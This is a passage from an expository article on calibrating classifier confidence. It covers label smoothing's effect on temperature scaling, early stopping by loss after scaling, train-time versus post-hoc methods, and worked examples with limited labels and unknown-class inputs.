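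To test the explanation, Wang and colleagues recorded the epoch from which the network classified each training image correctly for the rest of training. Images learned late are presumably harder. With cross-entropy, the images' largest logits were spread over a wide range and partly separated early images from late ones. Label smoothing and the logit penalty squeezed these logits into a narrow range where the groups overlapped. During training with label smoothing, the lowest ECE that temperature scaling could achieve began to rise around the tenth epoch on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and it rose earlier and further with stronger smoothing. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the rise begins when the network starts to fit the hard images while the smoothing holds back the easy ones.

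Part of the damage may be repairable. In the example, the softer network still gives the two groups different confidences, so a step function could map 0.90 to 0.99 and 0.79 to 0.70. On CIFAR-10, histogram binning lowered the ECE of label smoothing to 0.009, compared with 0.007 for cross-entropy. But binning can lower ECE while merging easy and hard cases, so this doesn't prove the information was intact. Xia and colleagues found a poorer ranking of errors after label smoothing, which is better evidence that information was lost.

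The interference is not universal either. In the 420 networks that Roschewitz and colleagues studied, the training losses no longer differed consistently after correction. Wang and colleagues also tried inverse focal loss, which made the networks more overconfident but gave a lower ECE than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 after temperature scaling. Plain cross-entropy did well on SVHN, and a mild focal loss was best on the news articles. It is safest to judge a training loss by its results after the intended correction. *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* describes an attempt to train networks for later correction by gradually freezing layers, but reports that this is very sensitive to the architecture and dataset.

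### Refine first, then calibrate

In their work on early stopping, Berta and colleagues conclude more generally that training should aim for low refinement error, even if calibration gets worse in the meantime, because a post-hoc map can remove calibration error but not refinement error.

They illustrate this with two equally common classes whose logits follow bell curves of the same width, centred at equal distances on either side of zero. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the logit within a class, and let the class averages lie $a$ standard deviations apart. The error rate depends only on $a$, and so does the refinement error. The classifier is calibrated when $s = a$, and otherwise the right temperature is

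$$T = \frac{s}{a}$$

With $a = 2$, the error rate is 16% for any $s$. If training has inflated $s$ to 4, a temperature of 2 removes all the calibration error. Training can keep increasing $a$ after $s$ has grown too large, and stopping at the lowest validation loss would then give up some of that improvement.

Their method changes which epoch one keeps:

1. After every epoch, fit a temperature on the validation set.
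2. Record the validation loss after scaling, which estimates the refinement error.
3. Keep the network from the epoch where this loss is lowest.
4. Apply the temperature fitted for that epoch.

Fitting and evaluating the temperature on the same validation data worked as well as a five-fold procedure that takes more computing, perhaps because there is only one number to fit. Berta and colleagues tested the method by training for 300 epochs with 10% of the training data held back. All log losses in the table are measured on test data after temperature scaling.

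| Data and network | Stop on log loss | Stop on Brier score | Stop on accuracy | Stop on loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer ResNet | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 0.123 | 0.121 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| CIFAR-100, 18-layer ResNet | 1.015 | 1.014 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | 0.798 | 0.803 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
| SVHN, 18-layer ResNet | 0.120 | 0.118 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
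| SVHN, wide ResNet | 0.109 | 0.110 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

The new rule lowered the loss by about 3% on CIFAR-100, well beyond the variation between runs, but made almost no difference on SVHN. Accuracy rose by about half a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and hardly changed elsewhere. These gains are modest, but the temperature fits take little time. Berta and colleagues suggest stopping on the Brier score instead, which avoids these fits, but on CIFAR-100 it did no better than stopping on log loss.

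In tests on 196 tabular datasets, the benefit became clear only at about 10,000 examples, 1,600 of them used for validation. Results on smaller datasets were noisy, and Berta and colleagues warn that the estimate can overfit a small validation set. For logistic regression on normally distributed data, their theory predicts a loss up to 25% lower.

The networks in these experiments were still trained with cross-entropy, so the results support choosing the epoch by refinement but don't show that a different training loss would give better refinement. In 2026, Hebbalaguppe and colleagues trained the features with a contrastive loss before fitting the classifier. With cross-entropy in the second stage, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 73.9% to 76.1% and ECE fell from 0.060 to 0.052, but the same first stage did badly with Mixup.

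### The case for calibrating during training

The strongest argument for train-time methods is that they can correct inputs differently even when the network gives them the same outputs. A network that labels street scenes might be right on 99% of pixels inside a road and 70% of pixels at its edge, but give both kinds the same probabilities. A post-hoc method that only adjusts the outputs must treat them alike, whereas training can adjust weights that respond to a pixel's surroundings. On PASCAL-VOC, a collection of photographs with a label for every pixel, the 2022 penalty of Hebbalaguppe and colleagues halved the calibration error of focal loss and outperformed temperature scaling.

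The ability to adjust confidence for each pixel helps only if the model can learn during training which pixels deserve less confidence, and it can't learn this from labels it has memorized. It could learn this from held-out data, but then the method would lose its other main advantage, that it needs no calibration set. A post-hoc method that uses the network's inner layers, such as density-aware calibration, can also vary its correction by input.

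For pixel labelling, the saving in data is smaller than it seems, because one held-out photograph of 500 by 400 pixels supplies 200,000 labelled pixels, although errors at neighbouring pixels are far from independent. The saving matters more when each label needs an expert's time.

*ACLS* (2023), which proposes an adaptive form of label smoothing, describes post-hoc methods as effective and computationally light but criticizes them for assuming that training and test data come from the same distribution. Most training losses share this problem because their strength is also set using in-distribution data. The two approaches can still be combined. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues allow for a post-hoc correction after training with their penalty if held-out data exist, though they don't recommend it.

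### Three worked choices

Suppose a company pays for access to a classifier that sorts documents into ten classes and returns only probabilities, and it can afford to label 500 documents. It can't retrain the model, measure feature distances or compute the energy score, which needs the logits, so it is left with post-hoc maps. Lacking the logits is not a great handicap for these maps. In the image experiments of *CalArena* where logits were available, temperature, vector and matrix scaling did not do significantly worse on log-probabilities than on logits.

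With 500 documents, temperature scaling is the natural starting point. A full matrix has 110 parameters, which leaves fewer than five documents per parameter, so it would need a penalty, as in structured matrix scaling. The company should adopt the matrix only if it gives a lower log loss than temperature scaling on held-out documents.

Rounding could be a bigger problem. If the service returns two decimals, a probability of 1.00 could be anything from 0.995 up, and no temperature can recover the differences among those values. Suppose 200 of the 500 documents have a confidence of 1.00, and 190 of those predictions are right. The company can replace 1.00 with the observed accuracy of 0.95, which has a standard error of 0.015, and fit a temperature to the rest.

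**A model in training with few labels.** A hospital has 1,000 labelled scans and trains its own network. Assume the network's error would be 20% if it trained on all 1,000 scans and, as before, halves with every tenfold increase in data. The last column gives the standard error of the accuracy measured on scans left out of training.

| Plan | Networks trained | Scans to train each | Error | Standard error |
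|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back 100 | 1 | 900 | 20.6% | 0.040 |
| Hold back 500 | 1 | 500 | 24.6% | 0.019 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 5 | 800 | 21.4% | 0.013 |

In five-fold cross-validation, each network trains on four fifths of the scans and predicts the rest, so every scan gets a prediction from a network that has not seen it. The hospital can fit a temperature to all 1,000 predictions and then average the five networks' outputs. It could instead train a final network on all the scans and reuse the temperature, though the temperature may then be slightly too high because a network with more data probably overfits less. Training on 1,000 scans is fast, so it is worth training five networks to use every label for both training and fitting the temperature.

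If five runs take too much computing, the hospital can use a fixed, mild combination of label smoothing and an entropy penalty, which needs no held-out scans. But it would then have no way to check that the strength of the combination suits its data.

A deployed system that will receive inputs from unknown classes needs a calibrated confidence for known classes and a filter for unknown ones. Suppose 1,000 inputs each get a corrected confidence of 0.80, and 950 of them belong to known classes. The system classifies 760 of those 950 correctly, which matches the confidence. The other 50 inputs belong to unknown classes, so overall accuracy is only 0.76. A filter that flags 80% of unknown inputs and 5% of known ones leaves 912.5 answers on average, of which 722 are correct. Their accuracy is 0.79, close to the confidence of 0.80. This assumes that the filter flags correct and incorrect predictions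 on known classes at the same rate.

A higher temperature could also lower the confidence to 0.76, but it would be wrong as soon as the share of unknown inputs changed. It is better to fit the temperature on known inputs that have passed the filter and rely on the filter to handle unknown ones. Softmax confidence is the best score to start with because it needs the least memory and computing. A feature distance justifies its extra memory and search time only if it catches more of the unknown inputs the system is likely to receive.

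Outlier exposure is worth adding if the team controls training and can collect images that resemble the expected unknowns. The team should then also measure how well confidence separates right from wrong answers on known classes, because Zhu and colleagues found that most methods for improving confidence make wrong answers harder to detect. After deployment, the team could estimate accuracy to within about 0.035 by labelling a random sample of 500 answered inputs. The sample would also show whether the classifier is answering inputs from unknown classes.
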